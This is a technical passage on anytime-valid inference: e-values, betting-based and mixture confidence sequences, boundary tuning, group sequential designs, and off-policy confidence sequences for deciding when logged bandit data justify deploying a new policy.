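After eight straight successes with λ = 1, the wealth against m is (2 − m)⁸. This is at least 20 for every m up to 0.546, so the tests reject those values and the lower confidence bound is 0.546. After ten trials with one failure, the wealth against m is (2 − m)⁹(1 − m), which is at least 20 only up to m = 0.495. If the failure came early, the bound is 0.495 and the tests do not reject 0.5, which agrees with the table. If nine successes came first and the failure last, the analyst can keep the bound of 0.605 from the ninth trial, because all the bounds hold simultaneously.

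The procedure runs infinitely many tests but doesn't divide α among them. A confidence sequence fails only when it excludes the true mean, which requires the test of that one value to reject. Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to α. The other tests concern false values, and rejecting a false value is not an error. (The pessimistic rule still splits α among the *options*, because each option has a true mean of its own.)

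If the stakes are positive and don't depend on m, the wealth falls as m rises. The rejected values of m therefore form a range starting at zero, and a bisection search can find its upper end without computing the wealth for every m.

The same calculation works on adaptively collected data, for the same reason as the earlier martingale bound. The analyst updates an arm's wealth only when the algorithm pulls that arm, and Ville's inequality then covers every possible pull count and stopping time.

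### The Gaussian mixture boundary

Many published penalties have a closed formula that requires no search. The most common one starts from the Hoeffding argument, which makes exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²/8) an e-value for any λ, where μ is the true mean. With S again the sum of each reward minus the true mean, and V = t/4 after t pulls, the product of these factors is

exp(λS − λ²V/2).

This is a test supermartingale, so with probability at least 1 − α it stays below 1/α at every t. For a positive λ, taking logarithms and dividing by λt gives a penalty of ln(1/α)/(λt) + λ/8. At α = 0.05, the penalty at 1,000 pulls is smallest when λ is about 0.155. That penalty is 0.039, the same as the fixed-sample bound, but with this λ the λ/8 term keeps the penalty above 0.019 however long the experiment runs.

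The method of mixtures removes this floor by averaging over λ. An average of test supermartingales, with weights chosen in advance, is itself a test supermartingale, because its expected next value is the average of theirs. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, the average is

∫ exp(λS − λ²V/2) · √(ρ/2π) · exp(−ρλ²/2) dλ.

The exponents add up to λS − λ²(V + ρ)/2. Completing the square turns this into

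S²/(2(V + ρ)) − ((V + ρ)/2) · (λ − S/(V + ρ))².

The first term doesn't involve λ and comes out of the integral. The second is the exponent of a normal density with variance 1/(V + ρ), which integrates to √(2π/(V + ρ)). The mixture is therefore

√(ρ/(V + ρ)) · exp( S²/(2(V + ρ)) ).

By Ville's inequality it stays below 1/α at all times with probability at least 1 − α. Taking logarithms and solving for S gives the boundary in the form that Howard and colleagues use:

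|S| < √( (V + ρ) · ln( (V + ρ)/(α²ρ) ) ) for all t.

Dividing by t gives the penalty, which now shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The constant ρ, which must be positive and chosen before the data arrive, sets the sample size at which the boundary is tightest. Because the normal weights include negative values of λ, the boundary covers errors in both directions. If a pessimistic rule uses only the lower bound, we can average over positive λ alone. Howard and colleagues note that the resulting one-sided boundary at level α is nearly identical to the two-sided boundary at level 2α.

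The derivation used only the exponential inequality, so the formula also applies to other data with a different V. For normal rewards with known variance σ², V is σ²t. For a bandit arm pulled N times so far, with rewards between 0 and 1, V is N/4.

The mixture boundary also holds when the mean reward changes from week to week. In that case, S is the sum of each reward minus its conditional mean given the history, and the boundary applies to the average of those conditional means to date. A bound on this average describes only the past, and the next week's mean may be lower.

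### Betting on bounded rewards

Hoeffding's factor must be valid for the most variable rewards possible, so it is conservative when rewards vary little. Suppose an arm returns exactly 0.5 on every pull. The factor at the true mean is exp(−λ²/8), which is below 1, so the wealth shrinks. Against the false candidate m = 0.4, the best constant λ is 0.4. The wealth then grows by a factor of exp(0.02) per pull and takes 150 pulls to reach 20.

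Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace the exponential with the multiplier from the hand calculation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the wealth against m is

K(t) = the product over i ≤ t of (1 + λ(i) · (X(i) − m)),

where the stake λ(i) may change with every observation and lies between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. These limits keep the wealth from going negative at the extreme rewards of 0 and 1. If m is the true mean, X(i) − m averages zero given the past, and each multiplier has an expected value of exactly 1. The wealth is then a test martingale and loses nothing on average at the true mean. On the arm that always returns 0.5, a stake of 1.25 against m = 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.125 per pull and reaches 20 after 26 pulls.

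This is an improvement for every dataset. The exponential exp(λ(X − m)) is convex in X, so between X = 0 and X = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Let A be the height of that line at X = m. By Hoeffding's lemma, A is at most exp(λ²/8). Dividing the line by A gives a linear function of X that equals 1 at X = m, so it has the form 1 + λ′(X − m) for some stake λ′. This function is at least as large as Hoeffding's factor for every possible reward, so switching from Hoeffding's factors to these bets never reduces wealth. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* likewise treats Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals as special cases of betting.

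The stake can adapt to the variance of the rewards. The default that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest for observation t is

λ(t) = √( 2 ln(2/α) / (σ̂²(t − 1) · t · ln(t + 1)) ),

where σ̂²(t − 1) is an estimate of the variance from the first t − 1 rewards only. They cap the stake against m at c/m, with c equal to 1/2 or 3/4, so that one bad reward can't wipe out the wealth. Steadier rewards lead to larger stakes, and false candidates drop out sooner.

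For a two-sided interval, the analyst splits the initial unit of wealth between a gambler who bets that the true mean is above m and one who bets that it is below. The analyst rejects m when either gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. Neither gambler's wealth can exceed their combined wealth, which is a test martingale when m is the true mean, so the error level is still α. A pessimistic rule that needs only lower bounds can give the whole unit to the first gambler.

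Betting assumes that the rewards have known bounds and that their mean given the past does not change, and an analyst should check both assumptions. If the mean drifts, one good month can raise the wealth of a gambler who bets on high rewards to 1/α. A rejection then shows only that the mean was above m at some point.

### Why the stake must be predictable

The stake may depend on anything known before the reward arrives, such as earlier rewards, the context, results from other arms or the output of a machine learning model trained on past data. Given that history, the stake is a constant, so the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(i) · (μ − m). This equals 1 when m is the true mean μ, however λ(i) was chosen from that history. A stake of zero, which skips the round, is also valid.

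If the stake depends on the current reward, the calculation fails. For example, the hypothesis m = 0.5 is true for a fair coin, but an analyst who sets λ = 1 when the coin shows a success and λ = −1 when it shows a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.5 on every toss. After eight tosses the wealth is 25.6, and the analyst is certain to reject the true hypothesis.

Real violations are usually less obvious. An analyst may tune the stake on the whole log and then apply it to the same log from the start, scale the stakes by the standard deviation of the full sample, or drop rewards that look like outliers. In each case, later data affect earlier bets. It is worth checking the code for a betting-based bound to confirm that every quantity in λ(i) was available before reward i.

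Trying several betting strategies on the same log and reporting the best one is also invalid, because the maximum of two e-values can have an expected value of up to 2. The analyst can instead average the strategies' wealth with weights set in advance. With two equally weighted strategies, this average is always at least half the wealth of the better one.

### Continuing after a promising result

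Optional stopping means choosing when to end one stream of data, while optional continuation means starting a new study because the last one looked promising. For example, a team might fund a second study of an alternative policy because the first ended with an e-value of 8, which is promising but below the threshold of 20.

The team can multiply the two e-values, E₁ and E₂, if E₂ is valid given the first study. Once the first study is over, E₁ is a fixed number and the expected value of E₂ under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The expected value of E₁ × E₂ is therefore at most that of E₁, which is also at most 1. If E₁ is 8 and the second study yields 4, the product is 32 and the team can reject the null hypothesis. The team may choose the second study's size, design and stakes after seeing the first study's results. If it decides against a second study, E₂ is 1.

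Multiplying p-values in this way would be a mistake. If the hypothesis is true and two independent p-values are uniformly distributed, their product is below 0.05 about 20% of the time.

The team must include the e-value from every study it runs in the product, even when the result is disappointing. If the second study gives 0.5, the product falls from 8 to 4. Including only the successful studies would bring back the bias that the method is meant to prevent. To get a confidence bound from several studies, the team multiplies the wealth across studies for each candidate mean m, which makes sense only if all the studies measure the same mean.

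A new study also has to start from the wealth at the time the old one stopped, not from the highest wealth reached so far. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that the highest wealth is generally not an e-value. After one toss of a fair coin at the stakes used above, the wealth is 1.5 or 0.5. The highest wealth so far, counting the initial 1, is 1.5 or 1, which averages 1.25, whereas an e-value can average at most 1 under the null. A crossing of 1/α still justifies a rejection even if the wealth later falls.

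Ramdas and colleagues show that if an earlier study reported only a p-value from a fixed sample size, 1/(2√p) is an e-value. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, so a second study would need to contribute a factor of 4 to reach 20. The conversion is conservative, because a single p-value would have to be as low as 0.000625 to reach 20 alone.

Multiplying e-values requires new data for each one. When two analyses use the same data, the team can average their e-values instead. The average is valid however strongly the e-values depend on each other, because its expected value is the average of their expected values. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) use this in *Universal Inference*. They split a dataset in half, fit a model on one half, and use the other half to compute the likelihood ratio of the fitted model against the hypothesis. They then swap the halves and average the two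 ratios. Each ratio is an e-value, but both depend on the whole dataset, so their product would not be valid in general.

### Why these methods rest on martingales

As shown earlier, coverage at every stopping time is equivalent to coverage at all sample sizes simultaneously. Ramdas and colleagues state the same equivalence for errors of any kind, such as false rejections.

They also prove that admissible methods must be built from non-negative martingales. A method is admissible if no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes strictly better. For a hypothesis that specifies a single distribution, they show that a sequence of e-values valid at every stopping time is admissible if and only if it is a non-negative martingale with an expected starting value of 1.

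To see why it has to be one, take any such sequence e(t). At each t, let L(t) be the highest expected e-value the analyst could obtain with any stopping rule from t onwards.

- L(t) is at least e(t), because the analyst could stop at once.
- L is never expected to rise, because waiting only removes options.
- L has an expected starting value of at most 1, because e is valid at every stopping time.

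A process that is never expected to rise equals a martingale minus an amount that never decreases. The martingale for L(t) is therefore at least L(t), and hence at least e(t), at every time, so it improves on e(t) unless the two are the same.

The result extends to confidence sequences because a confidence sequence is admissible exactly when its test of each candidate value is admissible, and admissible tests compare martingales with 1/α. The previous section's bound, which split α over 1,010 possible pull counts, is valid without using a martingale, but some martingale construction does at least as well.

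This has limits in practice. When a hypothesis includes many distributions, the proof that martingales are necessary assumes a single reference distribution that gives positive probability to every event possible under any of them. The set of all reward distributions on [0,1] with a given mean has no such reference. For that set, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove separately that every test martingale is the wealth from some predictable sequence of stakes. Many different martingales are admissible, so admissibility doesn't determine which one an analyst should choose. It does suggest that it is useful to ask which martingale or supermartingale the proof of any proposed anytime-valid bound relies on.

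### From Ville to e-values

Jean Ville introduced his inequality in his 1939 doctoral thesis, which put betting at the centre of probability theory. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential likelihood ratio test, which compares a running likelihood ratio with a threshold. According to Ramdas and colleagues, Wald knew of Ville's thesis but proved the test's error guarantee from scratch.

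Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins defined confidence sequences in 1967. Over the next decade, Robbins, David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai developed them further, mostly using mixtures and mostly for data from known families of distributions. Howard and colleagues trace several later revivals under other names, including Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull's "repeated confidence intervals" in the 1980s and the "always-valid" intervals used for online A/B tests in the 2010s. Researchers on multi-armed bandits needed the same guarantee to identify the best arm. Howard and colleagues extended the mixture method to data whose distribution is unknown apart from conditions such as bounded rewards.

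The e-value vocabulary is more recent. Glenn Shafer used the term "betting scores", Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators used "e-values", and Peter Grünwald and his collaborators used "safe" e-values for closely related statistics. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas then used betting to construct the intervals for bounded means described above. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) has an extensive bibliography on the wider theory, including work on merging e-values and testing many hypotheses at once.

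## Choosing the boundary and calculating the extra width

Many confidence sequences are valid for the same data, and they differ in how wide they are at each sample size. Once a sequence uses all of its allowed error probability, narrowing it at some sample sizes widens it at others. The analyst therefore has to decide, before the data arrive, which sample sizes matter most.

A convenient test case is unit-variance sub-Gaussian data, for which exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²/2) is an e-value for every λ. Normal data with variance 1 qualify, and so does any reward confined to an interval of length 2. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalties are half as large. Let S again be the sum of each observation minus the true mean μ. A boundary is a curve u(t) such that, with probability at least 1 − α, |S| ≤ u(t) at every sample size t. The penalty at sample size t is u(t)/t. Writing it as β/√t makes boundaries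 easy to compare, because the usual normal approximation has β = 1.96 for every t when α = 0.05.

### Four families of boundary

Howard and colleagues compare four kinds of boundary. In two-sided form they are:

| Boundary | Formula for u(t) | Growth | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ln(2/α)/λ + λt/2 | t | By hand |
| Stitched | 1.7 √( t (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) ) | √(t log log t) | By hand |
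| Normal mixture | √( (t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ)) ) | √(t log t) | By hand |
| Discrete mixture | the s at which Σ wₖ exp(λₖs − λₖ²t/2) reaches 2/α | √(t log log t) with suitable weights | Numerical root-finding |

The linear boundary comes from a single stake λ, so its penalty never falls below λ/2, the floor described earlier. With the λ that is best for t = m, requiring validity at all other times adds no width at m. Away from m, β grows by the factor (√(m/t) + √(t/m))/2.

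Stitching joins many linear boundaries. It divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the last, gives each epoch a share of α, and uses the line that is best for the middle of the epoch. In the table's version, the first epoch gets 32% of α, the second 12% and the tenth 1.3%. By time t there have been about log₂ t epochs, so the current epoch's share of α is roughly a power of 1/log t. A penalty depends on the logarithm of its error level, so the formula contains log log t. The constant 1.7 comes from smoothing the joined lines into one curve.

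The normal mixture averages over stakes with a normal density. At time t, only stakes in a range about 1/√t wide contribute much to the average. The normal density is nearly flat around zero, so that range has weight proportional to 1/√t. For the average to reach 1/α, exp(S²/(2t)) must therefore be of order √t/α. Solving for S gives a boundary that grows like √(t log t).

A discrete mixture replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of stakes, each smaller than the last by a constant factor. The analyst can slow the boundary's growth to √(t log log t) by choosing weights that put more mass near zero than a normal density does. The boundary has no closed formula, but Howard and colleagues provide R and Python packages that compute it numerically.

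### The law of the iterated logarithm

No valid boundary can grow more slowly than √(t log log t). For independent observations with variance 1, S/√(2t ln ln t) comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, with probability one, by the law of the iterated logarithm. S therefore crosses any boundary that stays below 0.99 × √(2t ln ln t) in the long run. A confidence sequence must eventually have β of at least about √(2 ln ln t), so its width relative to a fixed-sample interval grows without limit.

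That growth is slow. The floor is 1.97 at 1,000 observations, 2.29 at a million and 2.58 at a trillion. Since 1.97 is barely above 1.96, the law accounts for very little of the extra width at ordinary sample sizes. The constants in the formula matter far more, and a boundary that grows faster can easily have better constants.

The table shows β for each closed formula at α = 0.05. The linear boundary and the mixture are tuned for 1,000 observations (ρ = 121.8).

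| Bound | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, one planned look | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Sub-Gaussian bound, one planned look | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Linear | 4.72 | 2.72 | 4.72 | 13.72 |
| Stitched | 3.99 | 4.12 | 4.21 | 4.28 |
| Normal mixture | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| Normal mixture ÷ normal approximation | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.82 |

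The stitched boundary grows more slowly at large sample sizes, but at 1,000 observations it is 36% wider than the mixture. The mixture stays narrower from about 85 to about 100 million observations. The stitched boundary is wider partly because its formula covers every sample size from the first observation. Starting its epochs at 1,000 observations lowers β at that sample size to about 3.15, but raises it to about 10 at 100 observations.

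Howard and colleagues made a similar comparison with boundaries tuned for 300 observations. The normal mixture stayed below both the stitched boundary and a discrete mixture across sample sizes spanning about three orders of magnitude. They note that the longest feasible experiment is rarely more than a hundred times as long as the shortest. Many online experiments run for at least a week to cover weekly cycles, and few run for 100 weeks. The normal mixture is therefore the sensible default for most applications, while a discrete mixture suits data streams with no natural end. The stitched formula is mainly useful in proofs.

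Neither kind of mixture boundary can be lowered at every sample size without losing the guarantee. Howard and colleagues prove that for any exact sub-Gaussian mixture boundary, some sub-Gaussian process crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to α.

### What anytime validity costs

At 1,000 observations, the penalty is 0.062 with the normal approximation, 0.086 with the fixed-sample sub-Gaussian bound and 0.096 with the normal mixture. The mixture's penalty is 1.55 times that of the normal approximation. Because penalties shrink like 1/√t, the mixture needs 1.55², or about 2.4, times as much data to reach the same penalty. A team that planned for 1,000 observations and a penalty of 0.062 would need about 2,400 observations with a mixture tuned for that sample size, or about 2,470 if it kept ρ at 121.8.

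The full increase applies only if the team needs such a small penalty. Suppose an option's true mean exceeds its threshold by 0.2. If the sample mean is close to the true mean, the mixture's lower bound rises above the threshold after about 260 observations, and the team can stop there. A team committed to a single look at 1,000 observations has to wait until then.

Howard and colleagues report that a discrete mixture stays within twice the width of the normal approximation over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The normal mixture in the table does so from about 91 to 1.4 million observations, just over four orders of magnitude.

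Mathis and Waudby-Smith attribute the extra width to two requirements, validity in finite samples and validity at all times. At 1,000 observations, moving from the normal approximation to the fixed-sample sub-Gaussian bound multiplies the penalty by 1.39, and moving from there to the mixture multiplies it by a further 1.12. By this calculation, finite-sample validity adds more of the width. It requires 1.92 times as much data, and validity at all times requires a further factor of 1.25. The penalty multiplier for validity at all times depends on the tuning, and is 1.41 at 100 observations and 1.31 at 100,000.

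How the extra width divides between finite-sample validity and validity at all times also depends on which requirement is dropped first. If the data are normal with variance 1, the mixture has no slack, so giving up finite-sample validity while keeping the mixture formula does not reduce the width. The whole factor of 1.55 then comes from requiring validity at all times. Large-sample methods reduce width when they replace a worst-case variance with the actual one, or when they also restrict the times at which the bound must hold.

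### Tuning the mixture

To make the normal mixture tightest at sample size m, set ρ = m/x, where x solves

x = ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1/α).

At α = 0.05, starting from x = 8 and substituting repeatedly gives 8.19, 8.21 and 8.21, so ρ is m/8.21. An analyst who splits α among several options should use each option's share in place of α in this equation.

The value of m need not be precise, but a low guess is safer than a high one. In the table, β is 3.04 at m observations, 3.57 at 100 times m, 3.82 at a tenth of m, and 8.94 at a hundredth of m. Howard and colleagues therefore advise a conservatively low m. A team that expects to decide after 1,000 to 50,000 observations should set m near 1,000.

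The formula for general data replaces t with the variance measure V, and ρ is on the same scale as V. For rewards between 0 and 1, V is t/4, so tuning for 1,000 pulls means tuning for V = 250, which gives ρ of about 30.4. Using 121.8, the value for V = 1,000, would make the bound tightest at 4,000 pulls. Some authors use ρ for a different quantity, whose square is the reciprocal of the ρ used here.

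### When the data vary less than the bound assumes

The largest avoidable part of the extra width often comes from overstating the variance. V = t/4 is right for an arm that succeeds half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but an arm that succeeds 1% of the time has a standard deviation of only 0.0995. With V = t/4, a normal mixture tuned for 10,000 pulls has a penalty of 0.0152 at that sample size. This exceeds the arm's true mean of 0.01, so the lower bound is usually negative and therefore uninformative.

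An empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence estimates the variance from the data and stays valid in finite samples. In the version that Howard and colleagues prove, V is the sum of squared differences between each reward and a prediction of it. The prediction must be predictable in the technical sense, and the average of the earlier rewards is a simple choice. Since these data are no longer sub-Gaussian on the scale of their own variance, the boundary has to allow for heavier tails. For rewards between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05, with V set to 1 if it is smaller, one closed form of the penalty is

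( 1.7 √( V (ln ln(2V) + 3.8) ) + 3.4 ln ln(2V) + 13 ) / t.

For the 1% arm after 10,000 pulls, V is about 99 and the penalty is about 0.0058. That is well under half the Hoeffding mixture's penalty, and small enough that the lower bound is typically above zero. The constant 13 makes the penalty large at small t. When the analyst doesn't need a closed form, Howard and colleagues suggest a mixture over a gamma density, which may be tighter. The betting method described earlier also adapts to the variance.

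*Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) constructs asymptotic confidence sequences by multiplying the normal mixture's penalty for unit-variance data by the sample standard deviation. The method requires independent observations and a condition slightly stronger than finite variance, but no known bounds on the rewards. For the 1% arm after 10,000 pulls, the penalty is about 0.0030.

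Waudby-Smith and colleagues call a confidence sequence asymptotic if there is an exact confidence sequence whose width, divided by that of the asymptotic one, tends to 1 with probability one. They reject a definition that only requires the chance of any miss after time m to be at most α in the limit of large m, because that chance tends to zero for a confidence sequence built for *any* error level. Mathis and Waudby-Smith avoid this problem differently, by recalibrating the intervals for each starting time m.

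An asymptotic sequence does not guarantee coverage at any particular sample size. After one observation, the sample standard deviation is zero, which makes the penalty zero, so the analyst cannot use the formula from the start. With the 1% arm, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 pulls all return zero. The interval is then the single point zero and misses the true mean.

Howard and colleagues tested nearly the same method by putting an estimated variance into the normal mixture. Over 1,000 simulated runs with a 1% success rate, it missed the true mean more often than the nominal 5%. Their empirical-Bernstein sequence controlled the error and was only slightly wider in large samples. It is therefore the better choice for a pessimistic rule when the rewards are bounded, because the rule's options often include some with few pulls or rare successes. Without known bounds, the asymptotic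 sequence may be the only one available.

### Cheaper bounds for less freedom

A one-sided bound lies closer to the estimate than a two-sided one at the same α. With ρ tuned for 1,000 observations, the one-sided normal mixture has a β of about 2.77 at that sample size, 9% below the two-sided value. However, the analyst loses the guarantee against underestimates and the 2R(π*) limit on the loss, which depends on that guarantee.

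Restricting the times at which the bound must hold can reduce the extra width much more. A team that plans five looks can give each an error level of 1%, which makes β 2.576 under the normal approximation. This is 31% above 1.96, so about 1.7 times the data is needed to reach the same width. The team may stop at any of the five looks, but it can't add a sixth or move one in response to the results.

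With finite-sample bounds, the same approach is a poor choice. The sub-Gaussian bound at an error level of 1% has β = 3.26. If the looks come at 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 observations, the mixture is narrower at every look except the first, where its β is 3.35. The mixture also allows looks at any other time. A team that wants finite-sample validity and plans more than two looks near the same sample size should generally use the mixture.

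Giving each look a fifth of α ignores the overlap in data between consecutive looks. Group sequential designs, common in clinical trials, account for this overlap. The estimates at the planned looks are jointly normal in large samples, and the correlation between two of them is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger. Numerical integration can therefore find the constant that makes the overall error exactly α.

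Pocock's design uses the same β at every look. McPherson's level of 1.07% for each of ten looks, mentioned earlier, gives β = 2.55. The O'Brien–Fleming design makes β proportional to 1/√t, so the boundary is very strict early on and close to the ordinary 1.96 at the end. It suits a team that wants to stop early only for overwhelming evidence.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith propose a method between these designs and a full confidence sequence. A *confidence horizon* holds at every sample size from a start m to an end Δm, with both fixed in advance. Its penalty is

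σ̂ · c · (m/t)^q / √m,

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and the analyst chooses q to set the shape. With q = 1/2, β is constant, as in Pocock's design. With q = 1, β falls over the window, as in O'Brien and Fleming's. To find c, they approximate the running sum by Brownian motion W and take the 1 − α quantile of the largest value of |W(s)| · s^(q−1) for s between 1 and Δ. For these two shapes they derive formulas that need at most one numerical integration, whereas a group sequential design needs one for each look.

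The table compares two-sided bounds at α = 0.05 for a team that may make its decision after 200 to 1,000 observations. The five looks are equally spaced. The last column gives the data needed to match the final penalty of a single planned look.

| Method | When it holds | β at 200 | β at 1,000 | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look | At 1,000 only | – | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Five looks | 4.56 | 2.04 | 1.08 |
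| Confidence horizon, q = 1 | Any time from 200 to 1,000 | 5.01 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| Pocock | Five looks | 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.52 |
| α/5 at each look | Five looks | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.73 |
| Confidence horizon, q = 1/2 | Any time from 200 to 1,000 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 1.95 |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | Any time, once the sample is large | 3.35 | 3.04 | 2.40 |

All of these figures rely on a large-sample approximation. For a team that will probably run to the end, an O'Brien–Fleming design or a horizon with q = 1 adds little to the final penalty. A one-sided horizon with q = 1 adds especially little for a pessimistic rule. At an error level of 5%, its final β is 1.96, compared with 1.645 for a single one-sided look.

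The guarantee holds only within the horizon's window, so it doesn't cover unplanned extensions past Δm. The window also has to start late enough for the normal approximation to be accurate, which took about 100 observations for a skewed distribution in Mathis and Waudby-Smith's simulations.

They also compared horizons with group sequential designs on normal data. The group sequential designs were slightly more likely to reject a false hypothesis by the end of the window, because they spend no error between looks. The horizons stopped sooner on average because they could stop at any time.

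Mathis and Waudby-Smith prove that their horizons and these group sequential designs remain valid on adaptively collected data, where each observation depends on the past, provided that the average conditional variance converges to a constant. They tested horizons in a simulated six-arm experiment that pulled arms with more variable rewards more often, and estimated each arm's mean with propensity-weighted scores. In one run with a window from 500 to 1,500, the horizons separated the best two arms at about 800 observations, while asymptotic confidence sequences never did. Coverage for individual arms was close to 95%, though slightly below it for some.

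Standard bandit algorithms may not meet the variance condition, because their propensities may never settle when two arms are equally good. Mathis and Waudby-Smith acknowledge that their conditions rule out some algorithms. The sub-Gaussian mixture does not require this condition and stays valid under any predictable sampling rule.

### Choices that must come before the data

Even when each boundary is valid on its own, analysts can lose the guarantee by recomputing ρ at each look so that the mixture is tightest at the current sample size. β is then 3.04 at every look, so the result is a fixed-sample interval with a larger constant. By the law of the iterated logarithm, it will eventually miss the true mean. For normal data, the chance of a miss between 100 and 100,000 observations is already close to 8%.

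Computing several boundaries and reporting the narrowest is also a mistake. In the first comparison, the linear boundary is narrower near 1,000 observations (β = 2.72, versus 3.04 for the mixture), but the mixture is much narrower at 100 or 10,000. An analyst who switches between the two, each at 5%, is guaranteed only 90% coverage.

The analyst can divide α among the boundaries and then safely report the narrowest one at every look. With three boundaries, dividing α raises the mixture's β at its tuned size from 3.04 to 3.41. Alternatively, the analyst can derive one boundary from an average of the underlying test supermartingales, as with the betting strategies earlier.

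If the true mean is constant, it is safe to keep the best bounds seen so far within a *single* confidence sequence, as in the earlier hand calculation. If the highest lower bound ever exceeds the lowest upper bound, either the sequence has missed the true mean or the mean has drifted. Howard and colleagues consider drift the likely explanation, and in that case the current interval is the one to report.

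## Deciding when logged data justify a new policy

Testing a candidate policy on live traffic can give some users worse results than the incumbent, the policy already running. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) proposes *gated deployment*, which keeps the candidate offline and uses only the data the incumbent collects. From these data, the team maintains a confidence sequence for the candidate's value minus the incumbent's. The team can check the sequence after every round, switching to the candidate once the lower bound rises above zero and dropping it if the upper bound falls below zero.

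One experiment tested gated deployment on images of handwritten digits. Each action was a guess at the digit, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The incumbent was a linear classifier, and the candidate was a more flexible one whose average reward was about 0.17 higher. The logging system gave each of the ten digits a probability of at least 0.01. At α = 0.01, the lower bound on the candidate's improvement, averaged over five runs, passed zero after 657 images. An A/B test that ran both policies, also monitored with a confidence sequence, needed only 440 images, because rewards observed directly vary less than rewards estimated from another policy's log. However, the A/B test gives 220 of its images to the worse policy, whichever one that is, while gated deployment runs a candidate only after it passes the gate.

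### From the log to a lower bound

Most of this section uses a constructed example. A website shows each visitor message A with probability 0.8 or message B with probability 0.2. The response rate is 50% for A and 70% for B, and each response is worth 1. The candidate policy always shows B. Its value is 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the current policy, but the team doesn't know either value.

In each round the system logs the context X, the action A, the reward R and the propensity e(a), which is the probability it gave each action a before choosing. The importance weight is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by that action's propensity, w = π(A)/e(A). Here w is 5 when the site showed B and 0 when it showed A. The weighted reward wR is therefore 5 after a response to B and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.2 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.70, which is the candidate's value.

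This works for any logging policy that gives positive probability to everything the candidate might do. If r(x, a) is the mean reward for action a in context x, the average of wR in that context is

Σ e(a) · (π(a)/e(a)) · r(x, a) = Σ π(a) · r(x, a).

The propensities cancel separately in every round. As with the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier, the logging policy can therefore learn as data arrive, provided its propensities are predictable. They may also depend on the current context. Karampatziakis and colleagues assumed a fixed logging policy and independent rounds, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues used this cancellation to remove both assumptions. The cancellation fails if an analyst recomputes old propensities with the latest version of the model, because the logged actions were not drawn with those probabilities.

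Learning affects the width because, as the algorithm concentrates on fewer actions, propensities for the others fall and the weights of any candidate that uses them grow. Molitor notes that a fixed floor under the propensities keeps the accumulated variance from growing faster than the number of rounds, so the bound narrows at nearly the usual rate. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) lets the floor fall over time as t^(−a) at round t, for some a below 1, and gives later samples less weight the more aggressively the algorithm exploits what it has learned. Without such reweighting, propensities that follow a floor with a = 0.5 can make the width shrink like t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

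### Adding a reward predictor

Weighted rewards are noisy. In the example wR has a variance of 3.01, although a single response has a variance of only 0.21 under B. If a model predicts the reward well, the analyst can weight just the part that the model misses. Waudby-Smith and colleagues replace wR with the *doubly robust pseudo-outcome*

φ = w · (R − min(r̂(X, A), k/w)) + Σ π(a) · min(r̂(X, a), k/w(a)),

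where r̂ is a prediction between 0 and 1 built from earlier rounds, w(a) = π(a)/e(a), and k ≥ 0 is a tuning constant. The two terms that contain r̂ cancel on average, so, as with the augmented estimator (AIPW) described earlier, a bad model widens the bound without biasing φ. ("Doubly robust" often refers to estimators that tolerate errors in the propensities, but that is not the sense here.) Setting k = 0 removes the predictor, and a very large k gives the AIPW estimator.

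The bet needs a lower bound on φ. The cap provides one by keeping w times the capped prediction at or below k, so φ is at least −k. Without the cap, φ could fall as low as minus the largest weight, which the analyst may not know and which may be unbounded.

The cap inside the sum must use each action's own weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues leave this implicit in their notation, so it is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose that in the website example r̂ is 0.7 for B and k is 1, and the code uses the logged action's weight throughout. Whenever the site showed A, that weight is 0, so the cap disappears and φ is 0.7. The average of φ is then 1.10 instead of 0.70, and the "lower bound" will eventually rise above any possible reward. Using each action's own weight also requires logging the propensity of every action the candidate might take, not just the one the system chose.

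### Betting on the pseudo-outcomes

From here the construction is the betting method of "Building a confidence sequence from e-values", with φ in place of the reward. To test whether the candidate's value is m, the analyst multiplies the wealth after each round by

1 + λ(φ − m), with 0 ≤ λ < 1/(m + k).

Because φ is at least −k, this limit on λ keeps the wealth from going negative. As before, the lower bound is the smallest m whose wealth is below 1/α.

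An upper bound needs a different calculation because weighted rewards have a lower limit but no known upper limit, which makes it unsafe to bet against large values. Waudby-Smith and colleagues replace R with 1 − R and r̂ with 1 − r̂, compute a lower bound on 1 minus the policy's value, and subtract that bound from 1.

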